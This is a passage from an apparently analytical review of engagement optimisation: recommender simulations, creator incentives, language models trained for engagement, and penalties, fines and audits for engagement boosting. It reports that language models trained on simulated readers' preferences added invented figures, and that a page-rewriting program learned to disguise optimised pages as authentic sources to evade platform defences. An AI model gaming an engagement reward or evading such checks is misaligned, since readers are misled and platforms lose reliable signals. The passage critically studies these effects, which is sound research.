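Mladenov and colleagues found that the best policy for a patient engagement maximiser in their model, rather than kale alone, is to show kale to dissatisfied users and chocolate to users whose satisfaction is above a certain level. Repeating two kale items and one chocolate item, for example, eventually averages 2.86 units of engagement per item, compared with 1.85 for kale alone and 0.61 for chocolate alone. Average satisfaction is about 0.70 under the mixture and 0.92 under kale alone. A ranker with a longer horizon therefore builds up satisfaction and then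 draws it down by showing clickbait. Users are far better off than under constant chocolate, but the ranker still gives up some of their satisfaction for engagement.

The cure also relies on dissatisfied users engaging less, which the model's formula guarantees. But engagement can fail to reflect what users say they want, as Christakopoulou et al. (2025) also point out. Someone who cannot stop scrolling may regret it and still engage just as much next month, and the ranker could not detect that regret at any discount factor. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, attribute compulsive use partly to difficulty balancing immediate rewards against long-term well-being. As their title indicates, they respond by changing the objectives. Other approaches add a penalty to the reward or use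 retention as the target.

A simulator that leaves out creators misses a further harm. RecSim's tutorial supplies ten new items at every step, with kaleness spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of them scores above 0.8 is 89%, whatever the ranker has shown before. If creators had learned to make chocolate and only 5% of new items scored that high, the chance would fall to 40%. In most steps, even a perfectly patient ranker would then have no item above 0.8 to show.

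A ranker trained on such a platform might still not be trained to account for its own part in the decline. Ie and colleagues treat each user as a separate problem, assuming that recommendations to one person do not affect anyone else. But when a creator turns to clickbait because it was popular, every later viewer is harmed, and only a tiny part of that harm reaches the user whose click helped cause the change. Extending the horizon for each user separately leaves out nearly all of the harm. The ranker would need a reward that covers the whole audience, or a separate term for creators, like the one in EcoAgent.

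A longer horizon could also be more effective if creators react to exposure. A ranker with δ = 0 gives all its exposure to chocolate, while the mixed pattern gives two thirds to kale, which gives creators of nourishing items more reason to continue. That may not be enough, because clickbait could still earn far more views per hour of work. Neither the chocolate and kale model nor EcoAgent can be used to test this, because neither includes a creator who chooses between making clickbait and making nourishing items.

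## Language models that write for simulated audiences and rankers

A language model can play the creator those simulations leave out. It writes actual text, so it can report a story accurately or exaggerate it. Researchers can then reward it for writing that gets a response. In experiments so far, the response has come from a panel of simulated readers, a simulated social network or an automatic ranker.

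### Training on the posts readers prefer

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For the posts, they gave the model a news article and asked for a post that would get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. They used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

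OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers from short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader saw two posts about the same article, commented on them and chose one to like. It is uncertain how closely such readers resemble people. However, Peng, Tian and colleagues found in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) that simulated engagement responds systematically to the amount of information and to what others commonly do.

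El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two drafts for each article, with some private reasoning before each. The researchers keep the draft that most readers prefer, along with its reasoning, and discard the other. Training makes the model more likely to write the preferred draft by minimising

loss = −log P(preferred reasoning and post | article)

Text feedback uses the same preferred drafts, but also trains the model to predict what each reader wrote about the pair:

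loss = −log P(preferred reasoning and post | article) − Σᵢ log P(comment of reader i | article, both posts)

El and Zou expected the model to learn from the comments which parts of a post are effective. A comment may explain that the opening was gripping and the ending dull, whereas a vote shows only which draft won.

They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on the test articles and used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the posts for two problems. The disinformation probe flags posts that introduce numbers or other quantitative claims that are not in the article. The unsafe-encouragement probe flags posts that encourage or glamorise harmful or illegal acts. El and Zou labelled 20 examples by hand for each probe, and their labels matched the disinformation probe on 18 and the unsafe-encouragement probe on 16.

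### Opposite results for two models

The social media results were as follows:

| Model and training | Wins against untrained version | Posts with numbers not in the article | Posts encouraging unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
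| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

After training with text feedback, Qwen's win rate rose to 57.5%, and its posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama also won more often after training, but its count fell from about 80 to 57, which was still slightly higher than Qwen's. Training on readers' preferences therefore does not always lead a model to make up more numbers.

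One test article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no casualty figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave 78 deaths, and after text feedback it gave 80. A post without figures cannot fail the disinformation probe, so some of Qwen's increase in disinformation may come from quoting more figures rather than getting a larger share of them wrong.

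A calculation gives some support to this explanation. Rejection fine-tuning only selects from what the model already writes. If 1.66% of drafts contain an invented number, at most about 3.3% of pairs include such a draft, so even if readers chose it every time, at most about 3.3% of the preferred posts would contain an invented number. Qwen ended at 3.97%. The difference could be chance, or Qwen may have learned a broader habit, such as being more specific.

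The probe also misses any falsehood that doesn't involve a number, so a post that named the wrong attackers in Quetta would pass. The measured rates are therefore a narrow indicator of quality and don't show whether the posts became clearer or more informative.

### The headline figures

El and Zou report in their summary that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. All three figures are for Qwen with text feedback, which had the largest gain in wins and the largest rise in disinformation of the four trained versions. The 16.3% increase amounts to fewer than three extra posts in 1,024.

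The summary's other figures combine results from different models or methods. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama made that gain after rejection fine-tuning, when misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain came from Llama with text feedback, but the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, where Qwen's gain was only 2.4 points.

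The summary gives the largest gain in each setting, but not always the largest harm. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 57.1% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, although its win rate barely changed. That case hardly fits the idea of a bargain in which a model becomes more successful but less safe.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, but the increases in harmful social media content mostly disappeared. Disinformation rose only for Qwen with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%, and unsafe encouragement fell in three of the four cases. Llama with text feedback won 55.8% of its contests with almost no change in disinformation or unsafe encouragement, so a model can become more popular without producing more of the measured harms.

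These results also suggest how much the rates vary by chance. The instructions to the untrained models don't mention the audience, yet the share of Llama's posts with invented numbers was 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second. This difference is almost as large as the fall that followed text feedback. El and Zou averaged three runs of each probe, but this doesn't show how much the results would change if they retrained the models.

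Their only test with people concerned sales. They recruited 40 participants, kept the 38 who passed attention checks, and asked them to choose between product descriptions written by untrained Llama and by Llama trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers. The significance test probably overstates the certainty of this result because it treats the choices as independent, although the same 38 people made all of them about the same 49 products.

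This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, at least for product descriptions. It does not show that people would prefer posts with invented figures. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may penalise fabrication. The simulated readers saw only the posts, so they had little chance to do the same.

### Training on simulated spread

A post's success on a social network also depends on whether its readers share it. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rewarding it for how far its posts spread through a simulated network.

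Each simulated user has an opinion between 0 (against the topic) and 1 (in favour). A separate program scores the post's sentiment on the same scale, and a user who sees the post engages if

|sentiment of the post − opinion of the user| ≤ 0.2

When a user engages with a post, that user's followers see it, and the process continues until nobody new engages. A post with a sentiment of 0.8 can therefore reach only users with opinions of at least 0.6, and only if a chain of such users connects them to the writer.

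The model's reward is

√(readability score × number of users reached)

with a deduction if the text drifts too far from what the original model would write. In the artificial networks, the model had to complete the phrase "Cats are the most". It normally wrote something positive, but in networks with mostly negative opinions it learned to write negative posts, which spread further. It also adapted to networks with mixed opinions, and it usually learned faster when the writer had a central position.

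Coppolillo and colleagues then used real follower networks from X, recorded around the Brexit vote and the Italian constitutional referendum of 2016. In the full Brexit network, prominent users with positive opinions biased the model towards their side, so the researchers trained it separately on the Leave and Remain communities. It learned to suit each one.

The experiment shows that a model can learn from engagement alone to tell audience members what they already think. It cannot show whether the content becomes less accurate, because sentiment is the only feature of a post's text that affects how far it spreads. A true post and a false one with the same sentiment would reach the same people.

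Even the readability score is a doubtful measure of quality. Coppolillo and colleagues use the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs and rises with longer sentences and words. A post at grade level 8 that reaches 200 users receives a reward of √(8 × 200) = 40. Raising the grade level to 18 increases the reward to 60, as much as reaching 450 users at level 8. The deduction for drift limits this gain, but the reward still favours harder text.

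### Contests between writers

In these experiments, one writer learns while the readers and networks stay the same. On a platform, rival creators adapt too. *LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which several language models compete to rank first for the same search query and can rewrite their documents after every round.

In the contests analysed, four or five copies of one small model competed for 30 rounds on each of 30 commercial queries. Each copy had a different persona, such as a student or an English teacher. Its prompt showed recent documents and how they had ranked, but not how the ranker worked. The main ranker converted the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranked the document closest to the query first. The contests had no users or clicks, so rank took the place of engagement.

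To measure quality, three crowd workers classified the top document in every second round as valid, stuffed with keywords, or spam. The document's grade is the number who chose "valid", from 0 to 3. In an earlier contest between students, the average grade rose from 2.05 to 2.15 over seven rounds. When four copies of Llama competed under the same ranker, the average stayed between 2.3 and 2.7 with no clear trend.

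*CSP*, an earlier version of the paper (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), reports that the grades fell only slightly in the contests between five copies. A keyword-stuffed document would lose points under this measure, but a dull or shallow one might still count as valid. The workers also judged only winning documents, so the grades do not show what happened to the others.

The loss of variety was clearer. The models tended to imitate the previous winner, and their documents became more alike. With five copies of Gemma, about 2.5 different documents remained on average. The students also imitated winners, but their documents stayed somewhat more varied. After seven rounds, their four-player contests averaged 3.8 different documents, compared with 3.6 to 3.75 in Llama's.

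Mordo and colleagues also tried telling the models not to copy each other. This preserved more distinct documents, but the top documents received lower quality and relevance grades in most rounds. A possible reason is that copying spreads whatever made the winning document relevant. Imitation can therefore leave users with fewer options while keeping the top result good.

Replacing the ranker, for example with a traditional keyword matcher, made little difference to any of these results. The choice of language model mattered most, which fits the contrast between Qwen and Llama in El and Zou's experiment. A result from one model may not hold for another, even under the same incentives.

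These writers only read about recent rounds in their prompts, so they do not learn in the way El and Zou's models do. *RLRF* (2025) builds on the same kind of contest but trains the writers by reinforcement learning on the ranker's feedback, to find strategies that work over the long term.

### Rewriting towards the winners

Some website owners edit their pages so that question-answering AI systems will cite them, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when many creators do this repeatedly. The simulation used 20 queries from each of six domains (retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates), with 5 to 10 documents per query. It repeated four stages for 20 rounds.

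Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, ranks the documents for each query. It is given them in shuffled order five times, and the simulation averages the results. The ranker never changes. To check whether rank is a reasonable stand-in for visibility, Gao and colleagues asked the same model to answer the queries and cite its sources. A cited document outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time.

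In the "Discriminate" step, a program measures 25 features of every document, such as length, number of headings, density of citations and similarity to the query. It labels the top 10% of documents as winners and fits a logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to winning. The five features with the largest coefficients become targets, each set to the winners' average.

Each losing document has about a 29% chance of being selected in each round. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, then rewrites it to bring the five features closer to their targets. It is instructed to keep all factual claims, invent nothing and keep roughly the same length. Winning documents stay unchanged.

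Every five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Quality is the average of the three scores. Gao and colleagues used models from three companies so that the judge would not favour its own writing. They also had three people rate 60 documents, and these ratings agreed moderately with the automatic scores (rank correlation 0.58).

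The main outcome is quality–ranking alignment, the rank correlation between how closely a document fits the winners' profile and its quality score. A higher correlation means that documents closer to the profile more consistently have higher quality scores.

| Domain | Alignment, start | Alignment, round 20 | Quality, start | Quality, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
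| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alignment fell in all six domains, by between 0.018 and 0.107, with an average fall of 0.068. Mean quality barely changed in News and Debate and rose in Retail. Quality fell most clearly in Books, where it dropped at every evaluation and ended 0.18 points lower.

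### How a signal can lose information when quality is stable

A platform might have ten guides to adjusting a bicycle brake, five good and five poor. Four of the good guides have clear subheadings, but only one of the poor ones does. A user who picks a guide with subheadings has an 80% chance of getting a good one. If the ranker favours subheadings, the other creators will add them too, and the chance will fall to 50%.

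Subheadings no longer help anyone tell the good guides from the poor ones, though none of the guides has become worse and the poor ones may be slightly easier to read. The same kind of loss occurred in Zou and Xu's model, where the top videos also got worse. Gao and colleagues' alignment measure does not show whether the ranker's top choices got worse.

Alignment compares quality with closeness to a profile of five features, whereas the ranker processes the whole text and might still identify a good document whose measured features look ordinary. The profile's features can also change from round to round, so the starting and final values may describe different profiles.

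The signal was weak from the start. Average alignment across the six domains fell by more than half, from 0.122 to 0.054. If closeness and quality both followed bell curves, the document closer to the profile would be the better of a random pair about 54% of the time at the start and 52% at the end, compared with 50% for an alignment of zero. A creator or platform that relied on the signal would therefore have been wrong nearly half the time even before the decline.

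Over the same period, the winners became easier to identify by their features. In Books, the chance that the regression would score a random winner above a random loser rose from 82% to 91%. A regression that accurately predicts what ranks highly therefore may not accurately predict what is useful. The estimated chance may be too high, however, because each domain had only about 10 to 20 winners, and a regression with 25 features can find patterns in so few cases by chance.

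### Whether the ranker's incentives caused the fall

Constant rewriting might weaken the link between features and quality no matter what the rewriting aims for. To test this, Gao and colleagues kept the same rewriting method in three domains but replaced the winners' profile with randomly chosen targets.

| Domain | Change in alignment, winners' targets | Change in alignment, random targets |
|---|---|---|
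| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The average change was −0.072 with the winners' targets and −0.007 with random ones. This suggests that adapting to the ranker mattered more than rewriting in general, although in News the fall with random targets was still about a third as large as the fall with the winners' targets.

Differences between runs make this less certain. In Debate, before any rewriting, alignment was 0.104 in the main experiment, 0.009 in the random-target control, and 0.050 in a third version that gave every losing document the same fixed chance of being rewritten. The gap between the first two values is larger than the fall in the main experiment. When alignment starts near zero, there is also less information to lose.

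The decline was also uneven. The average across domains dropped to 0.068 by round five, then fluctuated between 0.054 and 0.072. In News, alignment rose from 0.164 at the start to 0.191 by round 15, then fell to 0.060 by the end, so a 15-round experiment would have shown an improvement there. Alignment was below its starting value in all six domains at round 20, which is still some evidence of a real decline, but the experiment provides little basis for predicting later rounds.

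Another control left the documents unchanged and repeated only the ranking and measurement. The similarity between documents stayed constant, as it must when their text is fixed. The variation in the alignment score under this control would be more useful, because it would separate measurement noise from the effect of rewriting.

Errors by the rewriting model are another possible cause. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked 3,472 rewrites and found invented content in 3.4% of them. It compared each rewrite only with the previous version, so it didn't count inventions carried over from earlier versions. A document that never won would be rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite had an independent 3.4% chance of adding an invention, a document rewritten six times would have a 19% chance of containing at least one.

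### What the designs can show about quality over time

| Experiment | What changes over time | Who or what rewards the text | How the researchers judge the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | One writer, in a single phase of training | Fixed panel of readers | Invented numbers and unsafe encouragement |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | One writer, over up to 500 training steps | Fixed network of users | Sentiment and reading level |
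| Mordo and colleagues | Competing documents, over 30 rounds | Fixed ranker | Crowd workers' verdict on every second winner |
| Gao and colleagues | Whole set of documents, over 20 rounds | Fixed ranker | Model's score for every document |

El and Zou's experiment gives the best evidence that a language model can develop a harmful habit nobody asked for, because the researchers rewarded only popularity. But they compared the model's writing before and after training, so the experiment cannot show whether the habit would grow, level off or disappear if readers learned to distrust the model. Coppolillo and colleagues follow their model through many steps but do not measure accuracy or usefulness.

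The contests and CHASE follow quality over many rounds. CHASE covers losing documents as well as winners, so it comes closer to measuring the quality of all the available content. But its rewriting model does not find tricks on its own, because the simulation selects the features and instructs the model to move towards them. In the contests, the models choose what to change, and the main trick they find is copying the winner.

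The models' instructions also partly explain why quality stays stable in these two studies. CHASE's rewriting model is not allowed to add facts or change the length much, so it can hardly make a thin document thorough, and it should not remove the substance of a good one either. Mordo and colleagues also tell their models to stay close to the original document. On a real platform, a creator can abandon a carefully researched series and make something else.

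In the game of Immorlica and colleagues, good work takes more effort than tricks. None of the four designs includes this trade-off, because a language model asked for one post uses about the same computation whether the post is careful or sensational. The experiments can therefore show which traits an audience or ranker encourages, but not whether creators would stop putting effort into research.

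Researchers could give each writer a limited budget to divide between checking sources and testing titles. If writers that earned more views moved their budget from sources to titles over successive rounds, and independent judges found their work less accurate, this would show directly how engagement can reduce the effort writers put into quality.

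## Penalties for engagement boosting

Engagement boosting is any action that raises engagement without raising quality. It includes tricks creators use to game the ranking and tendencies in the ranker, such as favouring alarming titles. A platform can lower the ranking score of an item that uses tricks, make tricks harder for the creator to use, or stop recommending the creator. If a program does the ranking or writing, its designers can also penalise it for moving away from a policy they already trust.

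### Deductions from the ranking score

In the game of Immorlica and colleagues, the ranker orders items by quality plus tricks, q + g. Suppose the platform deducts λ points for every unit of tricks it detects. The number λ is the penalty weight, and the score becomes

score = q + (1 − λ)g

The following calculation extends their linear game and does not come from their paper. A unit of effort spent on quality adds one point to the score. The same effort spent on tricks produces 1/γ units of them, which add (1 − λ)/γ points. Tricks remain the better buy as long as (1 − λ)/γ is above 1, so creators drop them only when

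λ > 1 − γ

If users are identical, a smaller penalty does not change how creators combine tricks and quality. The penalty lowers the scores of their items but keeps the items in the same order, and a creator's chance of winning depends only on that order.

With two creators, τ = 1 and α = 1, crossing the threshold has these effects:

| Gaming cost, γ | λ must exceed | Quality consumed | User welfare | Engagement |
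|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.67, unchanged | 0 → 1.67 | 2.33 → 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 → 0.67 | 0.08 → 1.67 | 1.19 → 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 → 0.67 | 0.27 → 1.67 | 0.74 → 0.67 |

A platform with γ = 0.5 could try penalty weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, find no benefit, and give up just before the one that works. It might also abandon an effective penalty because engagement falls by 44% when creators drop their tricks. The easiest tricks need the largest penalties. A penalty on alarming titles, for example, has to cancel nearly all the score they bring.

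The change would be less abrupt on a platform with varied creators and users. A creator with a talent for headlines might have a γ of 0.1 and keep using tricks until λ passed 0.9, while one with a γ of 0.6 would stop when λ reached 0.4.

When users differ in tolerance, even a small penalty can have some effect. Suppose γ = 0.5 and one item has a quality of 0.3 and 1.3 units of tricks, which users with a tolerance of 1 just accept. Another item has a quality of 0 and 1.7 units of tricks, which only users with a tolerance of 2 accept. Without a penalty, the more tolerant users see the second item, which scores 1.7 against the first item's 1.6. With λ = 0.3, they see the first item, which scores 1.21 against 1.19. The penalty therefore moves exposure towards the better item even though λ is well below the threshold of 0.5.

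### Detectors that make mistakes

A detector may mistake good work for boosting. A strong opening can come from careful editing, but it also resembles a clickbait hook. If the detector counts a share δ of quality as boosting, the score becomes

score = (1 − λδ)q + (1 − λ)g

and creators drop tricks only when

λ > (1 − γ) / (1 − γδ)

There is now an upper limit too. Once λ exceeds 1/δ, quality lowers the score, and creators do best by making no effort at all. With γ = 0.5, the workable range is as follows:

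| Share of quality counted as boosting, δ | λ must exceed | λ must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

A penalty can therefore still work with a poor detector, but the platform has to choose λ more carefully. When δ reaches 1, the detector cannot distinguish quality from tricks, and no penalty weight helps.

Even a large penalty can fail to deter tricks if the detector misses some items completely. Suppose γ = 0.5 and every creator but one has given up tricks. The remaining creator can make an item with no quality and one unit of tricks for half a unit of effort. The item loses if the detector catches it, but otherwise it scores 1, and the rivals' quality never exceeds 1. Using tricks is therefore worthwhile whenever the detector misses more than half of such items, however large λ is, because a score penalty can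 take away only the current recommendation. In general, the chance of being caught must be at least 1 − γ to deter tricks. Below that level, creators would use tricks at least some of the time, and the clean jump in the first table would not occur.

### When good work carries the tricks

A platform may also penalise tricks lightly because they appear in its best content. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, study this problem in generative engine optimisation, the rewriting of pages to attract citations from AI systems. Each page in their model has a quality and an amount of manipulation, and ρ is the correlation between the two. The platform wants to reduce the citations gained through manipulation, but it is also worse off when its penalty pushes down good pages.

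With λ standing for the strength of the penalty, their formula for the platform's best choice has the form

λ* = max(0, (B − kρ) / R)

Here B measures how much a small penalty cuts citations of manipulated pages, k measures the harm from pushing down good pages, and R is a positive number that is larger when strong penalties are harmful or bring diminishing returns. The best penalty falls as ρ rises, reaching zero at ρ = B/k. For example, if B = 0.3 and k and R are both 0.5, the best penalty is 0.6 when quality and manipulation are unrelated (ρ = 0), 0.3 when ρ = 0.3, and zero when ρ is 0.6 or higher.

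Immorlica and colleagues predict this positive correlation, since users tolerate more tricks in better content, but the two models lead to different advice. Xu and colleagues hold the correlation fixed while the platform chooses its penalty, and their formula is an approximation for small penalties. In the linear game, the correlation exists because creators compete for engagement, and a λ above 1 − γ removes the tricks but keeps the quality. A platform that assumes the correlation is fixed might never try a penalty large enough to change it.

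Xu and colleagues also simulated repeated contests between a program that rewrites pages and a platform that tries to resist it. On shopping queries, with a small Gemini model writing the answers, the platform's most severe defence was to reject suspicious pages. This removed 50.2% of the rewritten pages' visibility and left them 50.8% below their level before any rewriting. Because the two figures are nearly equal, rewriting must have gained the pages almost nothing, so the defence mostly removed visibility they would have had anyway.

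Milder defences had little effect. Labelling suspicious pages, moving them down and warning the answering model removed 2.7% of the visibility, and deleting typical optimisation phrases removed none.

The rewriting program also adapted to the penalties. In the first round, it mostly changed formatting, such as headings and bullet points. By the third, it was presenting pages as authentic sources and avoiding a style that looked optimised. Over five rounds under the warning defence, the pages accumulated unsupported claims and their quality fell. Xu and colleagues express a defence's effect as the product of how accurately the platform has inferred the rewriting strategy, how large the edits are, and how strong the penalty is. If all three fall by 30%, the effect falls by about two thirds. They propose keeping the penalty and adding a credit for checkable facts as a positive signal of quality.

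### Pinterest's penalty for shallow closeups

Pinterest, where users browse and save images, has tested a score penalty on real users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty, which applies to "shallow closeups". A closeup is the enlarged view a user gets by tapping an image. On the home feed, it counts as shallow if the user leaves it very quickly and does not then do something that suggests real interest, such as saving an image.

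Shallow closeups, which last less than a second, were much less likely than longer ones to lead to such actions, and more likely to end the session. They were about as common as saves, so the ranker had plenty of examples to learn from. The ranker predicts the probability that a user will give an image a shallow closeup and gives this prediction a negative weight in the score, as X does with blocks and reports.

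The first online test used a one-second cut-off for everybody. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention trended down among less active users. The new ranking also drew activity away from other parts of the service.

The researchers then looked at active and less active users separately. The chance of a useful action rose sharply at around one second for active users and at around half a second for less active users. The first version had therefore penalised images that less active users had looked at briefly but with interest. In the linear game, δ represents this kind of error.

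The second version kept the one-second cut-off for active users and used half a second for the rest. Over a month, it had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one meaningful action | +0.16% |
| Sessions without one | −0.40% |
| Total time spent | +0.35% |
| Time on the home feed | +0.2% |
| Time on related images | +0.5% |

Users also hid and reported images less often, and the numbers of daily and weekly users trended upwards in both groups. A separate penalty on the ranker for related images used a two-second cut-off and did not depend on what the user did next. It raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.14% and the number lasting longer than five minutes by 0.70%.

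Penalising one kind of engagement thus increased overall engagement, whereas overall engagement fell by 44% in the linear game. The game has no return visits and shows each user a single item, so it leaves out the main commercial reason for a platform to penalise clickbait, which is that a user who has just opened three disappointing images may close the app.

The tests provide little evidence about how the penalty would affect the supply of content. Home-feed experiments covered 1.5% of traffic, so creators had almost no reason to change their work, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the images. "Meaningful action" is also a broad category that includes closeups themselves. If the penalty applied to all traffic, some creators might find ways to hold a viewer for slightly more than a second.

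### Fines and audits

A fine acts on the creator's costs. Suppose a platform charges creators an expected amount f for each unit of tricks, whether or not it shows the item. In the linear game, the cost of an item becomes q + (γ + f)g. Creators drop tricks when f exceeds 1 − γ, so the threshold is the same as for a score penalty. The difference lies in what happens below it. With γ = 0.5, the two penalties compare as follows:

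| Size of λ or f | Quality, score penalty | Quality, fine | Welfare, score penalty | Welfare, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

A small fine has the same effect as any other rise in γ, so quality falls while welfare rises slightly. A small score penalty takes nothing from the creator, so the creator's behaviour stays the same.

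The platform can combine the two, since creators drop tricks once γ + f + λ exceeds 1. At γ = 0.5, a platform that already had a fine of 0.2 would need a λ of just over 0.3 to make creators drop them. The fine alone would reduce the quality of the platform's content by about two thirds.

Unlike a score penalty, a fine can make up for rare detection. If inspectors catch one item in five and charge 3 for each unit of tricks, the expected fine is 0.6 per unit, which is enough at γ = 0.5. However, a platform cannot easily collect more than it owes a creator, and a large fine seriously harms the creator when an inspector is wrong.

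In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, the platform can pay new creators a one-off bounty for passing a trial. If creators can fake a pass with probability η, quality has less effect on whether they pass, and the bounty must grow by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − η) to provide the same incentive. With η = 0.2, it must be about a quarter larger. Audits that reduce faking therefore also reduce the bounty needed.

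More creators also collect the bounty. If half would have passed honestly, 60% now pass, and the expected payout per new creator rises by about half. Random audits with a penalty φ discourage faking and so lower η. The paper therefore treats spending on clean measurement as a way to save on bounties.

The paper does not include a calculation of how large the penalty φ should be, but a simple example gives a rough idea. Suppose passing is worth 100 to a creator and the platform audits 5% of passes. A creator with an even chance of passing honestly gains 50 on average by faking, so the penalty has to exceed 1,000 to deter them. For a creator who would pass only one time in ten, the gain is 90 and the penalty has to exceed 1,800. Creators with the weakest work gain the most from faking, so a penalty just large enough to deter the average creator will not deter them.

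### Removing creators who fall below a standard

Hu and colleagues use the threat of losing all future recommendations to stop creators' effort from fading under a slow-learning ranker. Their algorithm, PunishHedge, works like Hedge, except that it permanently stops recommending any creator whose effort falls below a threshold, even once. A creator who expects thousands of future recommendations has much more to lose from this than from missing a single recommendation.

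With n creators, a discount factor β and a cost of eᶜ for effort e, they set

threshold = (β/n)^(1/c) × (1 − ε)

where ε is a small safety margin. The formula comes from a creator's choice just before the final round. Skipping the effort saves eᶜ at once. It also gives up a 1/n chance of a recommendation in the next round, which is worth β/n today. The creator is indifferent when eᶜ = β/n, and the margin makes staying slightly better. The break-even point is the same in every earlier round, once the creator takes into account the effort that staying would require later.

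Hu and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, the game has only one equilibrium. In it, every creator makes exactly the threshold effort in every round except the last, when there are no future rounds to consider. Creators don't exceed the threshold because the underlying algorithm still learns too slowly to reward extra effort.

With β = 0.9, quadratic cost and a negligible margin, two creators each make an effort of 0.67 for as long as the game lasts. Under ordinary Hedge, effort is at most 0.09 by round 10,000. The guarantee weakens as more creators share the audience, with effort falling to 0.30 for ten creators and 0.095 for a hundred.

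If the platform sets the threshold too high, creators will do better to accept removal. With two creators who each have half the audience, for example, a threshold of 0.8 would cost each of them 0.64 per round for a benefit of 0.45. To choose the threshold, the platform needs to know how patient creators are and what effort costs them. The proof also assumes that all creators have the same costs. If costs differed, a threshold that suited the most capable creators could drive out the rest.

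Creators also have to put their effort into content users want. Suppose half the users want only cycling videos and half want only cookery. A second algorithm removes creators for too little effort or for the wrong mix of topics, and it requires the same mix from every creator. If that mix matches the average taste, each user gets about 71% of the benefit of the effort. With two creators, user welfare is 0.47. With ten equally common and unrelated tastes and ten creators, it drops to 0.095.

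A third algorithm, PunishUserUtility, gives each creator a separate standard. It removes a creator whose content falls short of that standard for any user, and sends each user to the remaining creator whose standard suits that user best. One creator can then specialise in cycling and the other in cookery, which raises welfare from 0.47 to 0.67. In the example with ten tastes, welfare is at least 0.30.

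Sending the whole audience to a single creator would produce the same figures in both examples, because a creator with no rivals can sustain more effort. This would surprise anyone who expects competition to improve quality. It also means the algorithm's guarantee for users does not protect the variety of creators.

Hu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve welfare above (β/(1 − β))^(1/c), which is 3 in these examples. The gap between 0.67 and 3 may mean that much better algorithms exist or that the upper bound is loose. The gap closes in one special case, where effort up to a certain level barely reduces a creator's utility and there are at least as many creators as types of user.

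Like Hedge, all three algorithms need information about the quality of all content, even content that nobody saw. Hu and colleagues leave open how to punish creators fairly when the platform gets feedback only on what it recommends, or has to infer quality from clicks and likes. When removal is permanent, wrongly failing 1% of good items would leave only 37% of faultless creators after 100 rounds.

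Inferring quality from clicks would bring back the original problem. Creators in this model cannot game the measure, but on a platform that removed channels for low engagement, they could quickly use an alarming title to stay above the threshold. Removed creators could also return under a new name. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants* suggests that where this is easy, a platform may need a stricter or slightly longer trial for newcomers.

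### Keeping an agent close to a trusted policy

When a program ranks or writes content, designers can limit boosting by restricting how far training changes its behaviour. They start from a policy π₀ that they trust, such as last year's ranker or a language model before engagement training. They then train a new policy π to maximise

average proxy reward − κ × KL(π, π₀)

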